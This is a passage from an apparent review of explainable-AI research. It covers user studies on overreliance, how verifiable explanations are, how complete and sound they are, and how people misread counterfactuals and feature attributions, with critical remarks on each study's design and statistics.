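| Easy | 1 cent | 1 cent | Yes | Yes |
| Hard | 8 cents | 1 cent | No | Yes |
| Hard, with a long explanation | 8 cents | 7 cents | No | No |

The explanation changes what a sensible person does only in the second row. If the bonus were raised to 50 cents, a check would be worth 10 cents, and people would check in every row.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The explanation was a highlighted path. When the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so people could detect the mistake.

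With easy mazes, people followed the AI's wrong answers equally often with or without an explanation. With harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance. In two further experiments, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check. One kind of explanation stopped where the AI had crossed a wall, so participants could look for the mistake at the end of the line instead of tracing the whole route. In the fourth experiment, larger rewards for right answers reduced overreliance. In the last, people were willing to give up more money for an explanation when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to understand.

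A highlighted path is unusual in that it can accurately record the AI's route and still reveal the AI's mistake. Users need no expertise to see the mistake, because everyone knows that a path may not cross a wall. A loan officer who reads that debt lowered an applicant's score by 30 points has no comparable rule for deciding whether 30 was too many.

Another approach is to force people to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier work in which Buçinca and colleagues tried this with measures such as making people wait before seeing the AI's explanation. The measures reduced overreliance, and participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. However, the measures also made people less likely to follow correct advice.

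### Explanations that let users verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations do not. For example, a reader can accept every item in a list of factors that influenced the AI's answer and still not know whether the answer is right.

They compare a useful explanation to a certificate in computer science. For some problems, finding a solution may take an exhaustive search, but checking one is quick. A person may have to try every turning to find a way through a maze, but checking a highlighted path takes time proportional to its length. Similarly, if an AI answers a factual question and quotes a sentence from a trusted source, the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence.

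Fok and Weld support their account with a table of 29 results from published experiments. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. The pair also did better in three of the other 24, but in those three it did so even when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped.

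The split is striking, but the results were already published when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. Two of the three ambiguous results come from Bansal and colleagues, and one of those is for logic questions, where Fok and Weld classify the explanations as unverifiable. That classification is debatable, because they define verifiability partly through psychological research on problems such as maths puzzles, where one person can show others that an answer is correct. A written argument for the answer to a logic question seems to belong in the same category.

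Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness to the model largely irrelevant for these decisions. A faithful list of factors does not let a user verify the answer, but an unfaithful argument might, if the user can follow it and each step holds. This is compatible with Baer and colleagues' finding that less accurate heatmaps made an AI harder to predict, because users need true information about the model to predict what it will do, but true information about the bird to decide whether it is a Cerulean Warbler. Fok and Weld limit their argument to advice on individual decisions, and accept that faithful explanations may help developers find faults in a model.

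The two accounts agree about hard mazes but differ about easy ones. A highlighted path lets people verify the answer in an easy maze too, yet it did not reduce overreliance there. Verifiability alone also doesn't explain why a larger reward made people more careful with the AI's answers. Both results make sense if people weigh the effort of checking against the reward. Fok and Weld's account is more useful when no amount of effort would be enough to verify the answer, as when a judge must estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Paying the judge more would not make it any easier to verify that prediction from a list of risk factors.

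### Testing both accounts on reviews and logic questions

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. People judged whether reviews were positive or negative with the help of highlighted words, or answered logic questions with the help of written arguments. The similar accuracy makes this a good test. When an AI is much better than its users, an explanation that only makes them follow its advice more often will raise their accuracy, so the experiment cannot distinguish following advice from understanding.

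People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence did not improve their performance further. Explanations, even those written by humans, made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have without it.

The explanations did not help, as both accounts correctly predict. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, the explanation saves no effort because checking an argument about a passage takes about as much work as reading the passage and answering the question. In Fok and Weld's account, highlighted words in a review show what influenced the AI but not that its verdict is right.

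Neither the effort of checking nor verifiability explains why people accepted more wrong answers with explanations than without. If an explanation saves no effort, people should be as careful as before. The same problem arises in Hunsicker and colleagues' study of applicants. Participants had to read the CV anyway to give a rating, so comparing it with the chart saved little work. Under both accounts, explanations should have brought no improvement, but they moved people's ratings closer to the wrong scores.

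Fok and Weld assume that explanations tend to increase trust whether or not the AI is right, and treat verification as the way to counteract this. Together, these two ideas fit the results better than either does alone. An explanation makes people more likely to accept the AI's answer, and a quick, conclusive check can lead them to reject it when it is wrong. The experiments have not established why explanations have this effect. Possible causes include anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or answer one sees, and the feeling of having understood.

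### What a bad reason reveals about the answer

Noticing a bad explanation is different from noticing bad advice. Fok and Weld point out that a highlighted path that crosses a wall proves only that this path fails, and the maze may still have a way through. The non-experts in the bird study saw photographs that did not match and rejected advice that was often right.

How much a user should read into a bad reason depends on how often the AI gives bad reasons for right answers and for wrong ones. Let p be the share of the AI's answers that are right, r the share of right answers that come with a bad reason, and w the share of wrong answers that do. When a user spots a bad reason, the chance that the answer is nevertheless right is:

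p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × w)

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and gives bad reasons for 10% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The chance that an answer with a bad reason is right is then 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.10), or 44%, so a user who notices a bad reason has good cause to check the answer. If the AI instead gives bad reasons for 30% of its answers, whether right or wrong, the chance stays at 80%, and a user who rejects an answer because of a bad reason will usually reject a right one.

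The bird study and the job-applicant study are at opposite extremes in how well an inaccurate explanation indicated a wrong answer. In the bird study, Morrison and colleagues showed every participant equal numbers of all four cases, so a mismatch between the explanation and the AI's answer was, on average, no clue to whether the answer was right. Only the explanation's content could help, as when the photographs happened to show the true species. Mismatched photographs still changed what people did. In Hunsicker and colleagues' job-applicant study, distorted bars appeared only beside wrong scores, so a participant who spotted one could have been certain that the score was wrong. Yet people who saw the bars moved less far from those scores than people who did not see them.

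Developers could estimate both rates by checking a system's explanations on cases with known answers, then tell users how much a bad reason should worry them. Users would struggle to work this out on their own, especially if, like the birders, they never learn which of the AI's answers were right.

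## How complete does an explanation need to be?

A partial explanation is quicker to read than a complete one, but it leaves the user to guess the rest. In a small 2013 experiment on a music recommender, people understood the system best when its explanations covered the most. Larger experiments since then suggest that an explanation can show too much. In one, people who saw all the workings of a model that priced apartments from eight facts predicted its output less well than people who saw none.

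### Four ways to explain a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues built a two-stage music recommender. Each participant named five artists. The program searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music service Last.fm for the 15 with the most similar tastes, and used their listening to pick 20 more artists. It then took the 25 most popular songs by each of these artists, which gave 500 candidates. In the second stage, 100 decision trees (branching sets of questions about features such as tempo and loudness) each predicted whether the participant would like a song. The eight songs with the most confident predictions became the playlist.

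The 17 participants, aged 19 to 34 with no background in computer science, listened to the playlist with explanations printed on paper. Everyone received one sheet on why the program had chosen each song, another on why it had chosen the artists, and a list of the song features it could use. The researchers varied soundness (accuracy) by changing how faithfully the song sheet described the decision trees. They varied completeness by changing how many of the similar listeners they showed, and whether they included the program's confidence in each choice and a flow chart of the whole process.

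| Group | People | Basis of the song sheet | Similar listeners shown | Confidence | Flow chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | 4 | The real trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium on both | 5 | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
| Sound but incomplete | 4 | The real trees | 5 | No | No |
| Unsound but complete | 4 | A rule with one feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

The one-feature sheet was simple but false. For example, it might name danceability and mark the other six features as not used for the prediction, although the real program combined several features. Even the fullest set of sheets was not literally complete, because it showed a sample of only four of the 100 trees for each song.

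After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the program had recommended it, and all participants answered more questions at the end. The researchers subtracted the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a score from 0 to 10. Participants gained points for mentioning features the program used, such as tempo, and lost points for mentioning features it could not detect, such as the singer's tone of voice.

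### What the fuller explanations added

People with sound and complete explanations had three of the four highest scores, and the best score was 8.4. In the final questionnaire, only members of this group correctly described how the program selected songs. The group with unsound but complete explanations had the second-highest average. The two groups with less complete explanations did worst, even though one of them had the real decision trees. Most people who read the medium explanations scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected these explanations to best balance detail and simplicity.

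Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness matters more than soundness. People in the two most complete groups averaged 5.5 correct mentions of song features and 4.6 incorrect ones, compared with 4.3 correct and 6.3 incorrect for everyone else. The flow chart seems to have helped most with understanding the process. People seldom referred to it, but half of those who did described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. Participants who saw more of the similar listeners also tended to understand better how the program chose artists. The confidence figures added little, since only two participants mentioned them, once each.

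The researchers also asked whether the explanations were worth the effort. Participants rated whether their time would be well spent if the recommendations improved, and whether they would spend as long learning about other recommenders. They also rated mental demand, effort and frustration. The researchers subtracted the sum of these last three ratings from the sum of the first two, and the two groups with the most complete explanations scored highest. The unsound but complete group scored more than three times as high as either of the less complete groups. That multiple means little, because the score subtracts three ratings from only two, but the order of the groups is still informative.

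A likely reason is that an overview makes the details easier to use. People with sound but incomplete explanations had to study decision trees without a chart of how the trees fitted into the process. One of them said she was "still trying to grasp and understand this whole thing". People who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail an average of 7.0 times, compared with 3.3 for the others. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) also reports that people in the 2013 study said they would attend to explanations only if doing so helped them control the recommendations.

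Unsound explanations reduced participants' trust in the system. The three lowest trust ratings came from people who saw the one-feature rule, and one of them could not understand why the program kept citing loudness. They also doubted that their explanations were complete, although no other explanations covered more. Across all participants, ratings of accuracy and completeness differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale, so people hardly distinguished the two properties.

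### How much 17 people can show

The researchers describe the study as qualitative and did not test whether the groups' scores differed by more than chance. If the explanations had made no difference, one group or another would still get at least three of the four highest scores about 12% of the time. The other results support the same conclusion, but they come from the same few people.

The design also makes it hard to separate soundness from completeness. No group had explanations that were both unsound and incomplete, so everyone with the least sound explanations also had the most complete ones. Kulesza and colleagues found that fewer people understood how the program chose artists as soundness increased, and they suggest that the complicated song sheets distracted people from the rest of the explanation. But the groups with sounder explanations also had less complete ones on average,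 which could produce the same decline. As evidence of distraction, the researchers report that people with the real trees looked at the flow chart 0.8 times on average, and people with the one-feature rule 1.4 times. But half of the people with the real trees had no flow chart. If the average includes them, those who had one looked at it about 1.6 times, which is more than the people with the one-feature rule did.

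Comparing groups that differ in only one property is safer. The group with more complete explanations did much better than the other group with the real trees. Among the two groups with the most complete explanations, the one with the real trees did better. Both properties seem to help. The claim that completeness matters more is based mainly on comparing the unsound but complete group with the sound but incomplete group, eight people in all. That comparison also depends on how severely the researchers reduced each property, and there is no common scale for judging whether replacing 100 trees with a one-feature rule is a bigger reduction than removing the flow chart, the confidence figures and ten listeners.

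Baer and colleagues' larger heatmap experiment cannot settle the matter, because it lowered both properties together.

### Teaching people how a system works

Two related experiments with more participants tested whether people benefit from learning how a system works. In the first, *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), 62 people used an internet radio program called AuPair for five days. AuPair played songs by artists similar to one the user named. Users could correct it by rating songs or by giving it rules, such as never playing songs from the 1980s.

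Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. For 30 of the participants, the researcher spent another 15 minutes on how AuPair decided that two artists were similar, what it measured in a recording and where it found words to describe an artist. Participants then answered six multiple-choice questions on how best to make the program do something:

understanding score = sum over the six questions of (correctness × confidence)

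Correctness was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and confidence ran from 1 to 4, so scores could range from −24 to 24. People who had the extra teaching scored higher on the first day (p = .004) and after five days (p < .001). They did not find the program more demanding to use.

Using AuPair for five days did not significantly change either group's average score. But people without the extra teaching became more confident that they understood it. Their average rating rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, nearly matching the other group's final 5.3. Someone who gets only a brief explanation may therefore never discover how much it left out.

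The extra teaching had less effect on what people got out of the program. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the music (p = .129). People whose understanding improved more over the five days tended to think their effort more worthwhile, but the improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in their answers. Confidence in using computers rose for 22 of the 30 people with the extra teaching and 16 of the 32 without it. The researchers got p = .011 by comparing the 22 of 30 with an even split, but comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about .06.

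### Explaining a model so that users can correct it

The 2015 study turned these findings into design principles. An explanation should be sound and complete but not overwhelm the reader. The published version adds a fourth principle, that explanations should be iterative, so that people build their understanding over repeated use. Kulesza and colleagues applied the principles in EluciDebug, a program that sorted messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. For each message, it showed the words that affected its choice, the effect of the number of messages already in each folder, and how it combined the two. Users could add or remove words and change their importance.

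The researchers gave 40 people this version and 37 people a version without explanations, which they could correct only by filing messages themselves. After 30 minutes, participants took a test on new messages, in which they had to say what would make the program choose one topic over another.

| Reason for the program's choice | Without explanations | With explanations | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obvious word, such as the name of the sport | 6.7 out of 8 | 7.3 out of 8 | .345 |
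| A less obvious word | 2.8 out of 8 | 6.8 out of 8 | < .001 |
| The number of messages in each folder | 0.6 out of 8 | 1.8 out of 8 | .099 |

Total scores were 52% higher with explanations, but the test favoured that group because only they could see a list of the program's important words, like the one in EluciDebug. Much of their gain on less obvious words may have come from reading the list, which is useful but is not the same as having learned how the program works. Most people in both groups got none of the questions about folder size right. EluciDebug had displayed this factor with every message, so showing a complete explanation did not guarantee that people took it in.

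People with explanations also trained the program more efficiently. Each correction raised its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, by an average of 0.34 percentage points with explanations and 0.16 without. The final scores were 0.85 with explanations and 0.77 without. Because the group with explanations could also edit the words directly, the experiment does not show how much of this advantage came from understanding.

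A model small enough to explain in full can be less accurate than a larger one. EluciDebug avoided overwhelming people by starting with a model that used only ten words, and the researchers' earlier tests had found no improvement from using up to 50. But when they retrained the models on every word in the messages participants had filed, F1 rose to 0.87 for the group with explanations and to 0.94 for the group without them, which had filed almost four times as many messages.

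### When seeing everything makes people worse

The strongest evidence that detail can do harm comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood using a model that multiplied numerical features of each apartment by fixed amounts and added the results. For example, each bathroom added $350,000.

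In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. One group had no model. For the others, the model used either two facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and it either showed or hid its calculation. The displayed calculations were accurate and complete. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The researchers chose the apartments so that both versions of the model gave the same price, with one exception, so the groups with a model differed only in how it appeared on the screen.

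After ten practice apartments, participants went through twelve new ones. For each, they predicted the model's price, saw it, and then gave their own estimate of the selling price. This design measured three things separately:

- **Predicting the model.** People who saw the two-fact calculation came closest to the model's prices. People who saw the eight-fact calculation were furthest off, and did worse than those who saw no calculation.
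- **Following good advice.** On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-fact calculation stayed no closer to the model's price than people with the hidden eight-fact model (p = .5). This cost them accuracy, because the model's estimates were better than theirs on average.
- **Correcting mistakes.** The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it ignored how odd that combination is. People who could see the calculation moved less far from the mistaken price than people who could not (p = .003).

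A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same three results. The results for another apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, were less consistent. In both experiments, people who saw the calculation estimated this apartment's price less accurately than people who did not, but their estimates were not significantly closer to the model's price or further from it.

The two-fact group understood the model best on ordinary apartments but was still poor at catching its error. Someone who knows that the model adds $350,000 per bathroom can work out why a third bathroom inflates the price of a one-bedroom apartment, but only if they notice the third bathroom. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the calculation distracted people from the apartment itself.

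Their other two experiments support this. In the third, people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and those who later saw the calculation corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. That comparison is loose, because the practice round was also shorter. The fourth experiment returned to the original procedure but gave some participants a text pointing out unusual apartments. As before, people who saw the calculation corrected the model less than those who didn't, but this difference almost disappeared among participants who got the text. The text made the page longer, so the amount of information alone cannot explain the harm, which depended on whether people looked at the fact that exposed the error.

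### More disclosure and less trust

Extra detail can also lower users' trust even when they haven't misread it. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied 103 people on an online course who had submitted an essay for peer grading. An algorithm adjusted the grades to account for harsh, lenient or unreliable markers.

The idea for the experiment came from a university class in which some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. Students were reassured when the instructor promised to correct for this, then upset again when they saw their original and adjusted grades. In the experiment, 39 people saw only their final grade, 34 also read how the algorithm adjusted grades, and 30 read that explanation and saw each original grade with its adjustment. They then rated how well they understood the process, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their fellow students.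 The average of these ratings was the measure of trust.

| Information shown | Trust when the grade was about as expected (0–6) | Trust when the grade was lower than expected (0–6) |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and how the algorithm adjusts grades | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Both of these and the original grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Describing the grading procedure closed the gap in trust between students who were satisfied with their grade and those who were disappointed. This was partly because satisfied students who read the description trusted the process less than satisfied students who saw only a grade. Showing the original grades brought the gap back. The amount of information had no overall effect on trust (p = .42), but its effect depended on whether the grade disappointed the student (p = .035).

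Kizilcec advises showing neither too little nor too much. The experiment gives limited support for a general rule about quantity, because the longest explanation also added a different kind of information, the original grades. A student who sees that one marker gave a much higher grade than the rest has a specific reason to complain, and a longer account of the algorithm might not have had the same effect. Each average in the table is based on only about 17 people, and Kizilcec tested the differences within rows rather than the fall from 3.72 to 2.77. The study also did not test understanding. Students who saw the original grades rated their understanding lower than those who read only the procedure, but they may have been expressing annoyance or have realised that the process was more complicated than they had thought.

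Lower trust can be the right result, as when a student sees from the original grades that the algorithm adjusted them poorly. A designer who gives only as much detail as produces the most trust could be hiding information that users need to challenge a decision.

### A short explanation omits, and a long one costs attention

Kulesza and colleagues (2015) describe the choice facing the designer of a complex model, such as one with 10,000 features. Explaining only the ten most important features for each output makes the explanation less complete, and explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree makes it less sound. A full explanation avoids both faults, but few people will read it.

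Suppose a model uses 50 equally important factors and a reader has time to study five. She learns 10% of what drove the output, whether the list is complete or contains only five factors. If the factors differ in importance and the five largest account for 60% of the output, a list of those five teaches her 60%, while a complete list in random order teaches her only 10% on average. Sorting the complete list by importance raises that to 60% and keeps the other 45 factors available.

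Sorting would put the loan applicant's postcode last, so a better order would depend on what the reader needs to know. The example also assumes that extra lines do no harm if nobody reads them, but people who saw the eight-fact calculation did worse than those who saw no calculation.

The apartment experiments and the music study are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. The flow chart in the music study showed how the other sheets were connected, whereas the eight-fact display gave people more numbers to combine. Additional information seems to help when it organises what readers already have, and to hurt when it distracts them from something more important. This could also explain why, in the maze experiments, a path that stopped at the AI's error reduced overreliance more than a complete one. But the experiments varied different things, and none tested this explanation directly.

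### Showing detail in steps

A designer can show a short explanation first and let users open more detailed levels. For example, a lender could start with the main reasons for a refusal, with one button that opens the full list of points and another that opens the scoring rules for all applicants. This keeps the first page short while still making the full explanation available to users who want it.

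After the music study, Kulesza and colleagues suggested starting with the concrete case and letting users move up to the general process, because people had referred to the sheets about particular songs and artists far more often than to the flow chart or the list of features. EluciDebug also explained itself in steps. Users could hold the mouse over a word to open a note on why the program had given it that weight.

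The main risk is that users never open the later levels. In the music study, people rarely used the flow chart even though it was on the table, perhaps because it never changed while the song sheets did. In EluciDebug, the researchers responded by building the general process into the explanation of each message, but few people learned that folder size mattered. Any fact that users need to catch an error or contest a decision therefore belongs on the first page, even if its effect on the output is small.

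The order of the steps may matter as much as their number. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the calculation corrected mistakes better when they had first made their own estimates. A medical system could similarly ask a doctor to read a scan first, then give its diagnosis, and only then offer a detailed explanation. None of these studies compared giving the same information in steps with giving it all at once, so the evidence for steps comes from what people ignored or overlooked in other designs.

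### Systems too large to describe in full

The music recommender had 100 decision trees, and the apartment model had eight numbers. A language model can have more than 100 billion numerical settings. Reading them all at one per second would take over 3,000 years and explain almost nothing. An explanation of such a system can be complete only at a chosen level of description or for a particular question.

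In *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* (a 2023 workshop paper, posted online in 2026), Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty ask whether explanations of large systems can be faithful, complete and understandable at once. They note that a deployed system may combine hundreds of models with other software, and that many researchers expect full explanations to become unworkable. They argue that people have always explained things too complex to describe completely, because the purpose of an explanation is to help someone learn. They would start with what a particular user needs to learn. In some applications, it may be enough to describe the system's limitations or let people try different inputs, without explaining the algorithm.

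Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty offer an argument without new data. They acknowledge a risk in it, because simplified explanations can make people think they understand more than they do. Important omissions are also harder to spot when nobody has a full account to compare the explanation with. The conflicts between accuracy scores that Shanklin and colleagues described make this harder still.

A narrower question can still have a short and complete answer. If an applicant asks whether her postcode could have affected the decision, "no" would tell her everything she asked, however large the model. But leaving postcodes out of the data would not be enough for the lender to say "no" honestly, because a large model might infer where she lives from other facts. Someone would have to test the system for this before the applicant could rely on the answer.

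## What do people wrongly infer from what an explanation leaves out?

An explanation can be true and still leave its reader with a false belief. A counterfactual, for example, does not show how important each factor was, and readers often assume that the factors it names mattered most. Suppose the declined loan applicant reads that the lender would have approved her with a higher income and a more secure job. The statement is true if those changes would have added 20 and 10 points to her total of −30. But she may conclude that her income and employment caused the rejection, when they were the only two facts that counted in her favour.

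### Stated and unstated information

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues measured how often people make such inferences. They recruited 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants read about a home health system that uses seven facts, such as glucose level, body mass index (BMI) and age, to classify a person's risk of a chronic disease as high or low. For 101 participants the system was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts, and for the other 99 it was a decision tree. Both models are simple enough that the researchers could guarantee every explanation was accurate.

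Each participant saw four kinds of explanation in random order, each for a different disease and patient:

- feature importance, a bar chart of how much the model relies on each fact overall
- a decision surface, a map of how one person's result changes as two facts vary and the rest stay fixed
- a counterfactual, such as "Had your glucose been 150 and your BMI 30, your risk would have been low"
- the model's architecture, meaning the equation with its weights or the tree itself.

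For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One could be judged true or false from the explanation. The other was about something the explanation left open, so the right answer was "cannot infer". After the counterfactual explanation, for example, the second statement was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven facts for this person.

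| Explanation | Correct on stated information | Correct on unstated information |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures come from the coefficients of the paper's regression. Between 61% and 80% of people gave a definite answer to a question that the explanation did not contain enough information to answer. People who did well on questions about the stated information did not do significantly better on questions about the unstated information (p = .10).

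Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading. The fairest comparison is between the decision surface and the counterfactual, because neither shows which facts were most influential. People understood the decision surface much better than the counterfactual, but were less likely to realise that it left this information out.

However, people may also choose "cannot infer" because they are confused. Participants chose it 1.9 times on average, although it was the right answer for four of the eight claims. Together with the scores in the table, this implies that they chose it for about 28% of the unstated claims and 19% of the stated ones. Some of the people who seemed to recognise an explanation's limits had probably not understood it. This could be why people scored better on unstated information with the counterfactual explanation, which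 they found harder to understand.

Some wrong answers may also have come from general knowledge. One unstated claim about the bar chart was that raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise their predicted risk of diabetes. The chart does not show the direction of any effect, but many people would believe the claim without seeing it. No group judged the claims without an explanation, so the study cannot show how many of the errors the explanations caused.

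Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On stated information, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong, for all four kinds of explanation. On unstated information, people who were wrong were more confident, though the difference was significant only for feature importance (p < .001) and model architecture (p = .03). This reversal may partly reflect unsure people choosing "cannot infer". That would less easily explain why average confidence fell only from 72 to 67 between stated and unstated information, while accuracy fell from about 64% to 28%.

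### How readers fill the gap

Interviews show the reasoning behind these errors. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) asked nine people without machine-learning training about an applicant for a higher credit-card limit. An AI had given the applicant a score of 31. Participants studied one explanation at a time and used only that explanation to answer four questions, including which three facts had affected the score most.

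When given a counterfactual, seven of the nine participants treated the facts it changed as the most important. Four also inferred from the direction of a change whether the applicant's current value had helped or hurt. One reasoned that if a fact had to increase, it must have counted against the applicant, which is the same mistake the loan applicant made about her income. With a feature attribution, four participants made the similar mistake of assuming that its scores showed how the prediction would respond to a change. One of them concluded that facts with negative scores needed to increase, but increasing such a fact could make the result worse.

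The third kind of explanation was a set of curves, each showing how this applicant's score would change if one fact varied and the others stayed the same. All nine participants tried to rank the facts by the slope or shape of their curves. A steep curve shows that changing that fact would matter, but not how much its current value contributed to the score.

The researchers call these explanations "leaky" because readers need to know hidden details of how a method works to judge what conclusions the explanation can support. Participants invented plausible rules for reading an explanation and applied them, and rarely decided that it could not answer a question. The interview may have encouraged this, since asking which three facts mattered most implies that there is an answer.

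### Pairing explanations to cover each other's gaps

To keep readers from filling gaps with guesses, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose pairing explanations so that each covers what the other leaves out. Their example is a model that predicts the risk of a heart attack. A feature attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most to a patient's risk, so he may think that lowering his cholesterol is enough. A counterfactual shows that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise would together change the prediction. Seen alone, the counterfactual could make him think that blood pressure and exercise mattered most, but the attribution shows that cholesterol did.

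The second explanation should add something new without repeating much of the first, and may be more general or more detailed. The two also need enough in common for a reader to connect them. The researchers express the value of adding explanation Y to explanation X as:

information gain = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y, and I(X; Y) is the amount Y shares with X. The formula is more a guide than a working measure, because the paper suggests only rough ways to estimate H, such as counting features or measuring length. The highest gain is not always best, since two explanations with nothing in common would be hard to combine.

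Showing the loan applicant the full list of points alongside her counterfactual would correct her belief about her income. A list of only the two largest penalties would leave the postcode hidden, because a second explanation fills only the gaps that its designer thought of.

The 2025 paper left tests on people to future work, and the 2026 interviews included a first test. Participants studied the three explanations separately, then saw them together on a dashboard that contained the answer to every question, but many kept their earlier misreadings. One participant had ranked the facts by their curves. When the attribution gave a similar ranking, the participant took this as proof that the curves showed importance. Participants also tried a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. One read an attribution but still believed that the facts in a counterfactual were the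 important ones. The interviews show that pairing explanations can fail, but nine participants are too few to show how often.

Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that corrects the misreading before it offers another explanation. If a user looking at the curves asks which fact mattered most, the chatbot explains why curves cannot show this and then provides a feature attribution. The researchers tested it with 316 people, who saw either attributions or curves. One group had only the explanation and a short description. A second used a chatbot that explained what the explanation could not show, and a third used the full chatbot. Chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants.

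Everyone then answered, without the chatbot, ten questions about two new applicants. The explanation supported an answer to four of the questions, and the right answer to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| What participants had beforehand | Score with attributions | Score with curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 49.3% | 40.1% |
| Chatbot that explained the limits | 61.5% | 49.2% |
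| Chatbot that explained the limits and gave another explanation | 76.0% | 72.0% |

All the differences within each column were statistically significant. But answering "cannot tell" every time would have scored 60%, and chatbot users had just been getting replies that an explanation could not answer their question. Only users of the full chatbot scored well above 60%, which required correctly answering some of the four questions that had a different answer.

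Pairing therefore seems to help people who have learned why the first explanation falls short. The experiment does not show whether pairing works without that correction, because no group received a second explanation without it. The researchers left out such a group because of what they saw in the nine interviews. The test measured whether people knew what an explanation could show, but did not ask them to predict the AI's outputs from everything they had learned.

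### Do people notice what is missing?

The chatbot can help only users who ask questions, and the experiment required everyone to ask. In ordinary use, people must first sense that something is missing. In *How people detect incomplete explanations*, Korman and Khemlani note that no causal explanation is literally complete, since one can always ask what caused the first cause. They propose that an explanation feels complete when the reader can picture it as a single sequence of events. If going outside made you breathe in pollen and the pollen made you sneeze, one sequence covers everything. If going outside made you sneeze and a cold also made you sneeze, you have to picture two separate possibilities, so the explanation feels less complete.

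Two online experiments, with 51 and 50 people, tested this. Participants imagined they were teachers marking students' explanations of an event. The explanations described invented things, such as a factory device called the "Zindo", so nobody knew the true account. Participants rated each explanation from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete).

| Form of the explanation | First experiment | Second experiment |
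|---|---|---|
| A causes B, and B causes C | 3.56 | 3.26 |
| A causes C, and B causes C | 3.02 | 2.83 |
| A causes B, and A causes C | 2.84 | 2.64 |
| A causes C | 2.71 | not included |

As predicted, chains of causes got higher ratings than the other two-part explanations in both experiments. The low rating for a single link contradicts the theory, because "A causes C" is also one sequence. Korman and Khemlani treat it as an exception. People may instead judge completeness by the number of steps leading up to the event, which is two in the chain and one in every other form. This simpler account would fit all four ratings.

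Under either account, people judged whether an explanation was complete from its form, which was all they had. A list of factors that each affected a loan decision has the form "A causes C, and B causes C". A sentence such as "Your debt raised your risk rating, and the rating led to the refusal" is a chain. If the results carry over to explanations of AI, which none of these experiments tested, a full list could seem less complete than a short chain that mentions only debt. The idea fits the music recommender study, where some of the people given the fullest explanations doubted that those explanations were complete.

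When people do sense a gap, they think less of the explanation. Korman and Khemlani cite a 2017 study of everyday explanations by Zemla and colleagues, in which explanations judged more incomplete also got lower quality ratings (r = −.65). They also describe a 2005 experiment by Legrenzi and Johnson-Laird on why a package had not arrived. People rated "the package went astray because it had the wrong address" as more probable than "the package went astray". The first statement cannot be more probable, because it can be true only if the second is. An added step can therefore make an explanation more convincing than it should be.

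People may notice gaps more easily in explanations they have to produce themselves. Wilson and Marsh (2023), in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, repeated the test for the illusion of explanatory depth with 51 students and five familiar devices, including a zipper and a car's ignition. As is usual in this test, students rated their understanding lower after explaining the devices, with ratings falling from 4.23 to 3.54 out of 7. The fall was larger for students who thought their explanations had left out large, important parts or covered little of what there was to say, and for those who described fewer causal links. Students' sense that they had left out small details or made mistakes did not predict the fall.

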